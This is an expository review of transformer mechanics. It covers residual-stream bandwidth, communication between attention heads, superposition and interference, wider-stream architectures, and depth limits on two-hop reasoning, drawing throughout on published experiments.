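Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much a model can get out of a vector. They froze a language model, put a single adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector until the model reproduced a given text. They then compared how surprising the text was to the model with and without the vector:

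information gain = bits of surprise without the vector − bits of surprise with it

Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book from a single vector with at least 99% accuracy. The average information gain was 4,866 bits, about 7% of the vector's nominal capacity of 65,536 bits. For strings of random words, the maximum was about half as long, at 792 tokens, but the information gain was nearly the same, at 4,541 bits. More tokens of a book fit in the vector because the model can predict much of the text without it.

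How much text a model can recover from a single vector depends on the model as well as the vector's width. Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 512 tokens of a book from one vector, while Pythia-1.4B, whose vectors are the same width, could reproduce only 160. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better training accounts for such differences.

A model can also predict 99% of the tokens correctly and still be unable to reproduce the text. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that almost all the errors were in the first two tokens. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.1% of the tokens right when it could see the correct text so far, but 0.4% when it had to continue from its own output. They therefore lengthened the text one token at a time until the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. This gave an average of 1,438 tokens and 4,391 bits, so the original estimate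 of capacity holds up fairly well.

But they also found that the model could do little with this information except recite it. When they put a crammed vector in front of a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell, even though the model could still read the original text. When the model had to write its own answers, its performance collapsed almost entirely. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector works by "brittle steering" and does not encode the text in a form the model can use flexibly.

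These experiments could overestimate or underestimate the bandwidth inside a network. The estimate would be too high if the optimizer finds vectors that no component would ever write. It could be too low because an input vector has to pass through the entire model and come out as text, while a vector in the middle of the network only has to work for the next components, which training has adapted to it.

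In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate the residual stream of Llama 3.2-1B into yes-or-no values. From these values, they estimated how much information the stream contained at different points in 262,144 texts. In every layer, the amount rose as the model read more tokens and then leveled off, with deeper layers leveling off later. Cho and colleagues interpret the plateau as a fixed bandwidth, but the stream may not have been full. Predicting the next token may require only limited information about the earlier text, or the small network may have missed finer details.

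### Narrow channels between heads

A single attention head uses only a small part of the stream. In Pythia-6.9B, from the research suite *Pythia* (2023), the stream has 4,096 dimensions and each head reads and writes 128 of them, or about 3%. Such a slice has a nominal capacity of 2,048 bits, less than the information in a minute of speech. The head's choice of which positions to read from is just as restricted. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) shows that the score between two positions depends on no more directions than the head has dimensions. The 32 heads in a layer could in principle write to the entire stream, but their slices overlap.

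The channel between two particular attention heads can be far narrower still. Researchers can test for such a channel by changing the supposed message and checking whether a later component behaves differently. This is a better test than the common method of training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property such as a text's language from the residual stream. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

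Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, did this in GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions and whose heads have 64 each. They started from sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads that produce this answer. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid, and a mover head copies the other name into the answer.

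Merullo and colleagues first measured how well the weights of two heads fit together:

composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the matrix with which the first head writes, W₂ is a matrix with which the second reads, and ‖W‖ is the overall size of a matrix. When Merullo and colleagues scored whole heads, the result was mostly noise, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. The connections stood out once they split each head into 64 components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one. In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the average. Each inhibition head sent information to the mover head through one dimension, and a head that detects repeated names sent information to the inhibition heads through two. They also looked for a similar channel in a third kind of connection, in which an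 earlier head changes what a later head finds when it searches for a match, but did not find one.

To test whether the model used these channels, they deleted one component at a time and measured the change in how much more attention the mover head gave to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the best-matching component of an inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, though deleting it from one of the four heads had little effect. They could also switch the mover head from one name to the other by replacing an inhibition head's output with a point along its one dimension. The direction in which they moved the point determined whether the model avoided the first or second name in the sentence, whatever the names were, so the useful content of the message was about one bit.

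One bit is enough to choose between two names, so this channel need not be a bottleneck. The researchers therefore designed a harder task, called Laundry List, in which the model reads a list of objects and then a shuffled list with one object left out, and has to name the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. One dimension was no longer enough to direct the mover head to every object. Using the three strongest inhibition components together, they could map a separate region in three dimensions for each place in the list. These regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at about nine or ten objects.

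The researchers then set the three components to the region for the correct object. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. This shows that the later heads respond to the channel. It doesn't show that the model could have produced the right setting by itself, because the researchers supplied the position of the correct answer.

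The stream has 768 dimensions and this map occupied three of them, so a shortage of dimensions in the stream as a whole probably did not cause the failures on long lists. A company can have the same problem if its offices share an excellent computer network but its order form has room for only three items. However, GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and the composition score does not work properly for the queries and keys of many newer models, which encode position differently. A few channels in one small model are also weak evidence of how the connections in a whole network are distributed.

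### Hewitt's objection

Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream deeply linear, because components read it with a multiplication and write to it with an addition. John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects that this gives researchers much less than it seems to. The stream is indeed the sum of everything the layers have written, but what each layer writes depends on what it reads, and not in a linear way. Suppose somebody adds a vector v to the stream at a middle layer. At the top, the result is

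new stream = old stream + v + changes in the output of every layer in between

The last term can be large and hard to predict. For example, suppose a neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. If its input is 0.5, adding 0.4 has no effect. Adding 0.8 produces an output of 0.3, but adding 1.6 produces 1.1, so doubling the message almost quadruples its effect. The rescaling step before each block, which Elhage and colleagues mostly leave out, complicates this further. If one component writes a vector that makes the stream ten times as long, the rescaling shrinks "Mexico" to a tenth of its size before the next layer receives it.

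Hewitt adds that one could write any layered network as a sum of its layers' outputs, by giving the latest layer a weight of 1 and all the earlier ones a weight of 0. Every layered network would then be linear if being such a sum were enough. He accepts that adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behavior in the intended way, and calls this a fascinating empirical finding. But he argues that the architecture doesn't guarantee it, so researchers have to judge each method by its results.

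I think this objection leaves the basic picture of the channel intact, because "Mexico" stays in the sum whether or not later layers respond to it proportionally. But the objection does mean that we can't infer from a message's arrival that it had the intended effect, since the effect depends on everything else in the stream. For the same reason, virtual weights describe only the direct path between two components and leave out whatever passes through the layers in between. This is less of a problem for the experiments with GPT-2 Small, because the researchers changed the message and observed what the model did.

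### Networks and organizations compared

| Property | Organization | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 13 to 39 bits per second of speech | Nominally 65,536 bits per token at each layer; about 4,900 in the test with text |
| Delay | Seconds for a call, days or weeks for a meeting or report | Less than a millisecond to the next layer, at 50 tokens per second |
| Fidelity | Each handoff can lose content, and people may withhold or distort it | No handoffs between layers, but later writing can blur or cancel a message |
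| Reach | Any direction, though mostly along a few links | All later layers, and later positions through attention; no earlier layer in the same forward pass |

Information clearly moves faster and with less delay between the parts of a transformer than between people in an organization. The transformer also avoids the losses that build up as information is passed through a hierarchy, since a vector can remain in the residual stream for many layers without any component repeating it. The organization has one advantage in which parts can reach each other, because a late layer in a transformer can influence an early one only after the model has produced a token and started another forward pass.

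The row for rate needs the most caution because its bits measure different things. The 39 bits per second for speech include only what a listener could not have predicted, while the 65,536 bits for the stream are storage space. An ordinary digital telephone line transmits a voice at 64,000 bits per second, so the vector's storage is equivalent to about one second of a phone call, not 28 minutes of speech. The 4,866 bits from the cramming experiment can be compared more fairly with the 13 bits per second for conversation, since both estimates use a language model to judge how surprising a text is. At that rate, 4,866 bits amount to about six minutes of talk.

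Equally surprising bits can contribute very different amounts to a decision. People usually do some thinking before they speak, and an engineer can spend a week carrying out a one-sentence instruction. An attention head only computes a weighted average. Much of the residual stream carries intermediate results, such as the fact that a name has occurred before, which in a company would never leave one person's head. A network may therefore need to move far more bits than a company to reach the same decision.

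To judge whether parts stay divided, it would be more useful to know how much of each part's results reaches the other parts that need them. The director in the earlier example hears one hour of talk for every 440 hours of work. The number of bits in a residual stream is not an equivalent figure for a network, because it includes information that no later component uses.

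## Does packing many features into one vector make the channel scarce?

The residual stream is wide, but many components share it. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers with 16,384 MLP neurons each, or about 524,000 neurons in total, and they all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 128 neurons per dimension, not counting the attention heads. One could therefore object to the argument from communication that a network's components compete for room in the stream much as departments compete for a director's time.

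Networks get around the shortage by storing more features than a vector has dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature is a direction in the stream that stands for a property or concept, such as "this text is in French". Only 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other in 4,096 dimensions, so any further feature has to overlap with others. A component that reads one feature then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. Researchers call this interference. How scarce the room is depends on how fast interference grows.

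### How fast does interference grow?

Suppose that every feature is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The overlap between two features is their dot product. To find its typical size, turn the axes until the first vector lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and a random vector favors no axis, so each square is 1/d on average. The typical overlap is therefore

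1/√d

which is 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions.

If k features are active at strength 1, a component that reads some other feature picks up k of these overlaps. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. The average square of their sum is k × 1/d, which makes the typical interference

√(k/d)

With 100 active features this is 0.16. With 1,024 it is 0.5, half the strength of a real feature.

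Suppose a component treats a feature as present whenever it reads more than 0.5. With 1,024 active features, it would wrongly detect an absent feature about 16% of the time. With 100 active features, this would happen only about once in 1,500 readings. But if the network has stored 100,000 features, nearly 70 absent ones would still look present. Keeping this down to one false alarm on average sets a lower limit on how many features can be active:

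| Features stored in 4,096 dimensions | Features that can be active at once |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 56 |
| 1 million | 45 |
| 1 billion | 28 |

Storing 10,000 times as many features only halves the number that the network can use at once. Similarly, English has hundreds of thousands of words, but a sentence rarely contains more than a few dozen.

Trained networks don't use random directions, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Training can reduce interference by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large model, so it's also hard to say how many are active at once.

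Interference can also be much worse than average if the overlaps add up instead of canceling. In that case k features produce interference of k/√d, which reaches 0.5 with only 32 active features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey what theorists have proved about such cases. If one fixed set of reading weights has to recover every possible combination of k active features out of N, to within a fixed error, the width has to grow roughly as

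k² × log N

A method that searches for a small set of features that could have produced the vector needs a width of only about

k × log(N/k)

provided that the directions are suitable. Transformer components read with fixed weights, so the k² formula is closer to their situation. But it covers every combination of features, and a network that can tolerate occasional mistakes may need less room.

### How training divides the room

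Much of the current work on superposition builds on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 when active and the second subtracts 1. One reader detects positive values and the other detects negative ones. This fails only when both features are active, because they then sum to zero. If each is independently active 5% of the time, both are active in only one case in 400. A network that gave the number to one feature and dropped the other would miss the dropped feature in one case in 20.

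To recover the packed features, the readers need a nonlinear step, such as a neuron that outputs zero for every negative input. The best linear reader would leave half of each feature's variation unexplained, however rare the features are. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart, and a nonlinear reader can then perfectly recover any one that is active alone. But if all three are active at equal strength, they add up to zero, the same vector as when none is active, so no reader can distinguish the two cases.

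In the toy networks, training gave some features a dimension of their own, made others share, and dropped the rest. Each feature gets between 0 and 1 dimensions, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the vector. Two features in opposite directions get half a dimension each, and three features at 120° get two-thirds each. Which features get a share depends on how common and how important they are.

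Large models seem to pack features more densely in some layers than in others. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. In the early layers, many neurons responded to several unrelated phrases, and identifying any one phrase took a combination of neurons. The middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to broader features, such as whether a text is Python code. Statistics on the weights suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. This evidence only covers neurons inside the MLP layers, so the stream between the layers could be more or less densely packed.

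### Storing features and computing with them

The parts of a network also have to compute new features from the ones they receive. To answer the question about Kahlo, for example, a component might have to detect both that the country is Mexico and that the question asks for a capital. Checking whether two features are both active is called an AND.

Computing ANDs takes much more room than storing their results. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit that rests on counting bits. Suppose a network design has to be able to compute any list of N ANDs, depending on how one sets its weights. The weights have to specify which pair of features goes with each output, which takes about N × log N bits. A layer of width m has about m² weights, each with a fixed number of bits. If the number of layers is also fixed, N can grow no faster than

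m² / log m

For m = 4,096, the formula gives about 1.4 million, but it leaves out a constant factor, so the real limit could be several times higher or lower. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to their limit for inputs with at most two active features. The limit applies to designs that must handle any list of ANDs, and a network for one particular list may be smaller. The number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width, as long as few are active at once.

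One construction that Shi and colleagues describe connects each neuron to a random set of input features and makes it fire when at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both "Mexico" and "capital" shows whether both features are active. Other active features can set off some of those neurons too, but the average is still accurate if few features are active. This accuracy is guaranteed only for extremely large networks. In one version, the width grows with the eighth power of log₂ of the number of features, and for a million features that power is about 25 billion.

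It is also uncertain whether ordinary training finds such solutions. In an experiment in the survey, a network with 50 neurons appeared to compute separate functions of 100 features. Later researchers found that an unintended mixing of the features in the training target explained its advantage. Without the mixing, a network trained with the usual squared error handled half the features and ignored the others. When the researchers penalized large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons, using five to seven for each feature. So a network may drop features even when a shared solution exists, depending on how training penalizes errors.

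The idea of shared neurons may extend from single ANDs to whole circuits. Imagine a network with 4,096 stream dimensions and 16,384 neurons per layer, and small circuits that need 16 dimensions and 64 neurons per layer each. If every circuit had its own dimensions and neurons, 256 would fit. If they share, the limit comes from the total number of weights, and roughly

(4,096 × 16,384) / (16 × 64) = 65,536

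would fit. This requires that each circuit can tolerate some noise and that any one input needs only a few of them. The argument is still a sketch, and is further along for stacks of MLP layers than for transformers. If it is right, a network runs out of weights before it runs out of room to store circuits, and a narrow stream mainly limits how many of them can work at the same time.

### Erasing earlier messages

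If room in the stream is valuable, we would expect components to clear away messages that are no longer needed. The neurons with opposite input and output weights are some evidence of this, and a four-layer language model provides a more direct example. An attention head in the first layer writes to the stream, and its output stays almost intact through the second layer. Six heads in the third layer then write nearly the opposite, which removes about 90% of it. This happened consistently across 300 texts. When researchers subtracted the first head's output from what the six heads copy, most of the erasure stopped, so the six heads were responding to that output.

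This is clear evidence of erasure but weaker evidence of scarcity. The researchers did not test whether later components used the directions the erasure freed. The six heads might instead prevent an old message from distorting the final scores. The model is also tiny, and other models may handle old messages differently.

A transformer can also weaken a message without erasing it. In many models, later components write more strongly than earlier ones, and the stream vector's length grows roughly exponentially with depth. The rescaling step before each block then shrinks older messages. If each layer writes 4.5% more strongly than the one before, a message from 30 layers ago has about a quarter of the strength of a new one. A shortage of room in the stream would explain why training produces this growth, but that is still a guess.

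### Wider streams as a test

If a lack of width holds models back, widening the stream should improve them. Larger models do have wider streams and make better predictions. According to one theory in the survey by Shi and colleagues, interference makes a model's loss proportional to 1/width, and a test on open language models found a power of 0.91, compared with the predicted 1. However, a wider stream in an ordinary transformer also means larger weight matrices, so the improvement could come from either. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, calculate that doubling the stream of a model like GPT-2 Medium doubles its number of weights and adds 94% to its computation.

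Mak and Flanigan got around this by replacing the vector at each token position with a matrix. A component stores its output x under a key q, which works like the label on a folder. A later component reads with a key r:

matrix = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + …

result = (r·q₁)x₁ + (r·q₂)x₂ + …

Here qx is the matrix formed by multiplying each number in q by each number in x. If r matches q₁ and has no overlap with the other keys, the reader gets exactly x₁. Longer keys make the matrix larger and let the keys overlap less, but the layers' outputs stay the same size.

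A matrix model with 305 million weights and a stream four times as large reached the same loss as a transformer with 405 million weights. It needed 58% less computation and 41% fewer training tokens, but training took 4% longer because each step ran more slowly. The models also differ in how their components read from and write to the stream, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

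In a second experiment, which comes closer, Mak and Flanigan trained six matrix models whose streams held between 384 and 4,096 numbers. The models differed by less than 1% in number of weights and computation. Every increase in width lowered the loss, and the widest model reached the same loss as the 768-number model with 23% less computation and 25% fewer tokens. The matrix by itself seems to offer little advantage, since the 768-number model had a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.43 for an ordinary transformer of the same width.

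The result also fits the mathematics of interference, since lengthening the keys from 12 numbers to 64 would reduce the typical overlap between random keys from 0.29 to 0.13. But making the stream more than five times as wide saved only about a quarter of the training. The models were small, and a model that starts with 4,096 dimensions may gain less.

Other researchers have widened the streams of larger models with hyper-connections, which keep several streams side by side, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams (A), writes its output to each of them with a separate weight (C), and mixes the streams with each other (B):

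new streams = B × old streams + C × layer(A × old streams)

*Hyper-Connections* (2024) reports that training loss improved as the number of streams increased, with almost no extra computation. But in larger models, the repeated mixing could amplify the streams by a factor of up to 3,000 and make training unstable. The Chinese company DeepSeek fixed this by allowing no negative weights in B and making every row and column add up to 1, which kept the amplification to a factor of about 1.6 (Xie, Wei and colleagues, *mHC*, 2025).

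DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with one stream and 63.4 with four. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 43.8 to 51.0. DeepSeek has since used the method in a released series of models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

These models have wider streams and new weights that control how layers read from and write to them, so it is hard to tell which change helps. Xie and colleagues credit most of the gain to mixing between streams, because adding it lowered the loss by 0.022, out of 0.027 for all three sets of weights together. But they added mixing first. With all three sets fixed at the values they used, every layer reads the average of the streams and adds the same output to each, which is equivalent to an ordinary transformer. Whichever set they made adjustable first would therefore have been the first to use the extra width.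 *GHC* (2026) reports that models without direct mixing perform about as well, which suggests that the mixing is unnecessary. Streams can still exchange information through the layers, which read from and write to all of them.

More room also helps only if the network uses it. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that trained models concentrate most of their signal and recognizable features in one dominant stream. Some of the benefit of hyper-connections may therefore come from the flexible connections rather than the extra room. But making the streams different at the start of training weakened the dominance and improved performance, so the extra room did have some value.

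*xHC* (2026) found large gains from increasing the number of streams from one to four, but little from adding more in the usual way. It attributes this partly to the layers not writing enough new information to fill the extra streams. In an 18-billion-parameter model, a version with 16 streams and layers that wrote richer information to them scored 4.0 points higher on average than DeepSeek's method. Beyond a certain width, the bottleneck seems to become how much new information the components write.

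Attention Residuals, a method from the team behind the Kimi models, addresses the fading of old messages, which the team calls dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a related problem: the output of layer 3 is still part of the sum at layer 30, but layer 30 cannot pick it out. Attention Residuals therefore keeps the earlier outputs separate and gives each layer a weighted average of them. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer l is

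a_l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_{l−1}v_{l−1}

where v₀ is the original token vector, the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers, and the weights α add up to 1. Layer 30 can give layer 3 a large weight and ignore most of the others.

A common version saves memory by adding up the outputs within each block of layers and keeping only the totals separate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses this version. The network has to store more vectors, but each layer still receives a vector of the ordinary width. Any benefit would therefore show mainly that networks have trouble retrieving earlier outputs from a sum, which is a different problem from having too few dimensions.

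### Is this an organization's kind of scarcity?

The experiments with wider streams suggest that space in the stream is scarce enough to make models less efficient. In that respect, a crowded stream is like an overloaded director who can ask about any of a thousand matters but can deal with only a few each week.

The effects on the parts differ, though. When the director runs out of time, the plant manager has to decide alone, using knowledge that nobody else has. When the stream is crowded, "Mexico" becomes a little harder to read for every later layer at that position. The network may get the answer wrong, but the decision doesn't fall to any single layer. The fading of old messages is more like what happens in an organization, because neighboring layers then receive each other's messages more clearly than distant ones do, like the cubicles within one of Simon's rooms.

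The shortage is also much easier to relieve in a network. DeepSeek made the stream four times as wide with 6.7% more training time, whereas a company cannot add hours to its director's week.

Competition for room doesn't give the components different goals either, as long as a single loss determines how the room is allocated. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) shows how designers could change this by training a model's streams toward different objectives instead of the usual shared one. Such a network would be more like a company with departments, but the division would come from the objectives, so widening the streams would not remove it.

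Scarcity probably matters most when a decision depends on many considerations at once. At 1,024 active features, the typical interference is half a feature's strength, so a component could easily miss a consideration or respond to one that isn't there. A network can avoid this by processing some considerations in earlier layers and passing on only the results, but each step uses up layers.

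## Does a fixed number of layers stop a network from combining what it knows?

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, and each runs once per token. To name the capital of the country where Frida Kahlo was born, the network must first identify the country. Suppose it identifies Mexico at layer 20, but layer 15 stores the fact that Mexico's capital is Mexico City. By the time "Mexico" reaches the residual stream, layer 15 has already run. The network holds both facts but cannot combine them in this forward pass, even if the stream has plenty of room.

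Layer 15 still can't use layer 20's result when the model moves on to the next token, because attention heads in layer 15 read earlier positions as they were when they entered that layer, before layer 20 added "Mexico". Heads in layer 21 and above can read what layer 20 wrote, at that position and at every later one, but heads in lower layers can't. A result from layer 20 reaches layer 15 only if the model outputs it as a token, which then enters the next forward pass at the first layer.

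The lookup would succeed if the network found the country earlier or also stored the capital in a later layer. So the limit matters when a question needs more steps in a row than the layers can fit, or when training has stored a fact only in layers that come before the point where the network needs it.

### What a single layer cannot look up

A prompt might name the mother of each of n people and each mother's closest friend, then ask for the closest friend of John's mother. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved that a single attention layer cannot answer such questions reliably if the lists are long enough. What each head reads is determined before the layer has identified John's mother. Similarly, if warehouse staff had to report to the sales department before hearing which item a customer wants, they would have to send the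 whole stock list instead of one number.

The proof involves three people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows every mother's closest friend, and Xavier has to name the closest friend of John's mother. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that he will need Helen, so her message has to cover all the mothers. If there are n mothers and each one's closest friend can be any of n people, there are nⁿ possible lists, and Faye needs log₂(nⁿ) = n log₂ n bits to specify hers. If she sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which one is right.

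An attention layer limits how much Faye can send. Each of its H heads delivers a weighted sum of d numbers, plus one number for the total weight, and each number has p bits. The layer must therefore get some questions wrong if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

If R is the shortfall, n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p, and the friends are assigned at random, the share of wrong answers is at least

R / (3n log₂ n)

A layer of Pythia-6.9B has 32 heads with 128 dimensions each. At 16 bits per number, Faye's list can contribute 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. With 10,000 mothers, she needs about 132,900 bits, so the layer answers at least 17% of questions wrongly. With fewer than about 5,300 mothers, the theorem doesn't guarantee errors.

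The theorem probably overestimates what a layer can do, because it lets Faye compress her list any way she likes, whereas a head can only send a weighted average. But the theorem covers only one layer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails for several. With two layers, the first can find John's mother and the second can look for her friend.

### Extra layers and extra width

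Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to several layers. Their task chains L lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before. The prompt lists the information in the worst order, with the table for the last lookup at the beginning, so the tokens there cannot know which entry will matter. A transformer with L layers cannot solve every case of this task if

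Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. One more layer makes the task easy, even for a model with very narrow layers. In an encoder, an older kind of transformer in which tokens can also read later tokens, about log L layers are enough. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from reading in only one direction.

Computer scientists have known a similar result about conversations for decades. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a list, and every entry tells them which entry to look up next in the other's list. They can follow this chain by taking turns, sending only the number of one entry each time. With one turn fewer, they may have to send exponentially more bits to make up for it.

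However, the inequality applies only to extremely long prompts. For two layers with the dimensions of Pythia-6.9B, Hdp is 65,536, or 2¹⁶, so n would have to be at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, a number with 1,234 digits. For 32 layers it would be far larger. The theorem shows that depth can matter more than width, but not that a 32-layer model will fail at any question people ask. Peng and colleagues also argue, using a widely accepted but unproven conjecture, that no model with a fixed number of layers can always determine whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a start to a goal. This result is also asymptotic, although they note that such difficulties often appear at much smaller sizes than the theory can guarantee.

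Trained models seem to use successive layers to follow a chain of facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) tested this by changing one intermediate result at a time. Changing the first entity had the strongest effect in the first layer, while changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers. This suggests that the necessary depth grows in proportion to the number of steps, though some chains have shortcuts. For example, a model that has stored who everyone's grandparents are doesn't have to look up the parents.

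Two lookups should still fit easily within 32 layers, so the number of layers alone cannot explain why models often fail at questions like the one about Kahlo.

### When the first answer arrives too late

Researchers call these two-hop questions, and the intermediate answer, such as "Mexico", the bridge. A model can answer correctly without finding the bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without working out the year, because that name often appears near Johansson's. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

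For *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They removed those that a model could complete from a shortened version, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They compared prompts that a model completed correctly with prompts that it got wrong even though it knew both facts.

To see when the model had found the performer, they copied the stream vector at the word "Imagine" into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe whatever the vector stands for. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the vector contained the bridge. They used the same method at the last word of the prompt to look for the spouse, Yoko Ono. They also blocked attention between the two positions, among other tests, to find out when information moved from one to the other. In the 32-layer LLaMA 3 8B, each event was first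 detectable at these layers on average:

| Event | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge appears at the end of the first fact | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Important information moves to the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| The final answer appears at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model answered correctly, the bridge usually appeared before attention moved information onward. When it failed, the information tended to move too early and the bridge tended to appear too late. The pattern was less consistent in the other five models. In four of them, information moved earlier in the failures, but the bridge appeared later in only three.

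Biran and colleagues then tested whether an earlier start would help. They took a vector from a later layer, ran the prompt again, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position, so that layers that had already run could process the result. This fixed between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. However, they counted a failure as fixed if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some of the successes may be luck. Using the method to answer questions would also require knowing which combination to choose.

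### When the first answer has the wrong form

Timing cannot be the whole explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", in separate documents. For 450 examples, the training also included answers to two-hop questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born. The test used 243 other examples, for which the models had seen only the separate facts. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B all learned the facts and could usually combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

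If the network stored these facts in random layers, the first would come before the second about half the time, so poor ordering alone should leave accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12 to 24 to force the right order, but the model still failed to combine them.

Llama 3 8B could still answer some two-hop questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It also answered some when it had learned one of the facts from its original training text. In this last test, the researchers taught it, for example, that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that language. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, but combined them correctly in only about 20% of cases. If it had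 combined them correctly whenever it recalled both, accuracy would have been close to 65%.

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the vector a network uses to output a name might not be one that a later component can use to look up facts about that person. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the network to produce "Hay" as an answer, whereas learning where Hay was born trains it to respond to "Hay" in a question.

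Shi (2026) tested this idea more directly in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model can state that someone is now a citizen of Japan, but often cannot name the head of state of that person's country. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 30% of such questions about newly taught facts, compared with 54% of corresponding questions about facts it already knew.

Shi first tested how early in the network the country has to be available. Inserting the model's own vector for the right country into early or middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26% across the models tested, not far below the 22–34% they reached when the question named the country. Inserting it into late layers did not help, which supports the idea that a network can produce a result too late to use it.

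But the newly taught facts had another problem. At the layer where the second lookup finishes reading the country, the vector was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, even though the model could output the new country's name. Replacing that vector with the right one roughly doubled the share of correct answers. Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the vector toward the form in which the model normally reads the country. Accuracy on the new facts rose to 71%, higher than on the facts the model had already learned.

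*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion with small artificial datasets. It finds that training can store the two facts using features that have nothing in common, so the second lookup can't use the output of the first. Adding examples that map each bridge to itself fixed the problem. Similarly, if one department of a company filed customers by name and another by account number, they could exchange all their records and still be unable to match them.

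### How far does the failure persist?

Larger models may be better at combining facts in a single pass. Balesni and colleagues found that leading models of the time did worse on two-hop questions about the real world without written reasoning than with it, though the gap seemed to shrink with model size. But a model may have memorized the answer to a two-hop question from its training text, so a smaller gap doesn't prove better reasoning. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) likewise distinguishes compositional processing, which goes through the bridge (the intermediate answer), from direct processing, which does not. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models perform the steps in layer order.

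A result from models trained specifically for research is less encouraging. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. After training on a trillion tokens, no model with 8 billion parameters reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. Both facts needed for the answer were in the prompt, so the models did not have to retrieve anything from their weights. The task needs only two lookups, so limited depth is an unlikely cause of the failure. The models had probably not learned the procedure yet.

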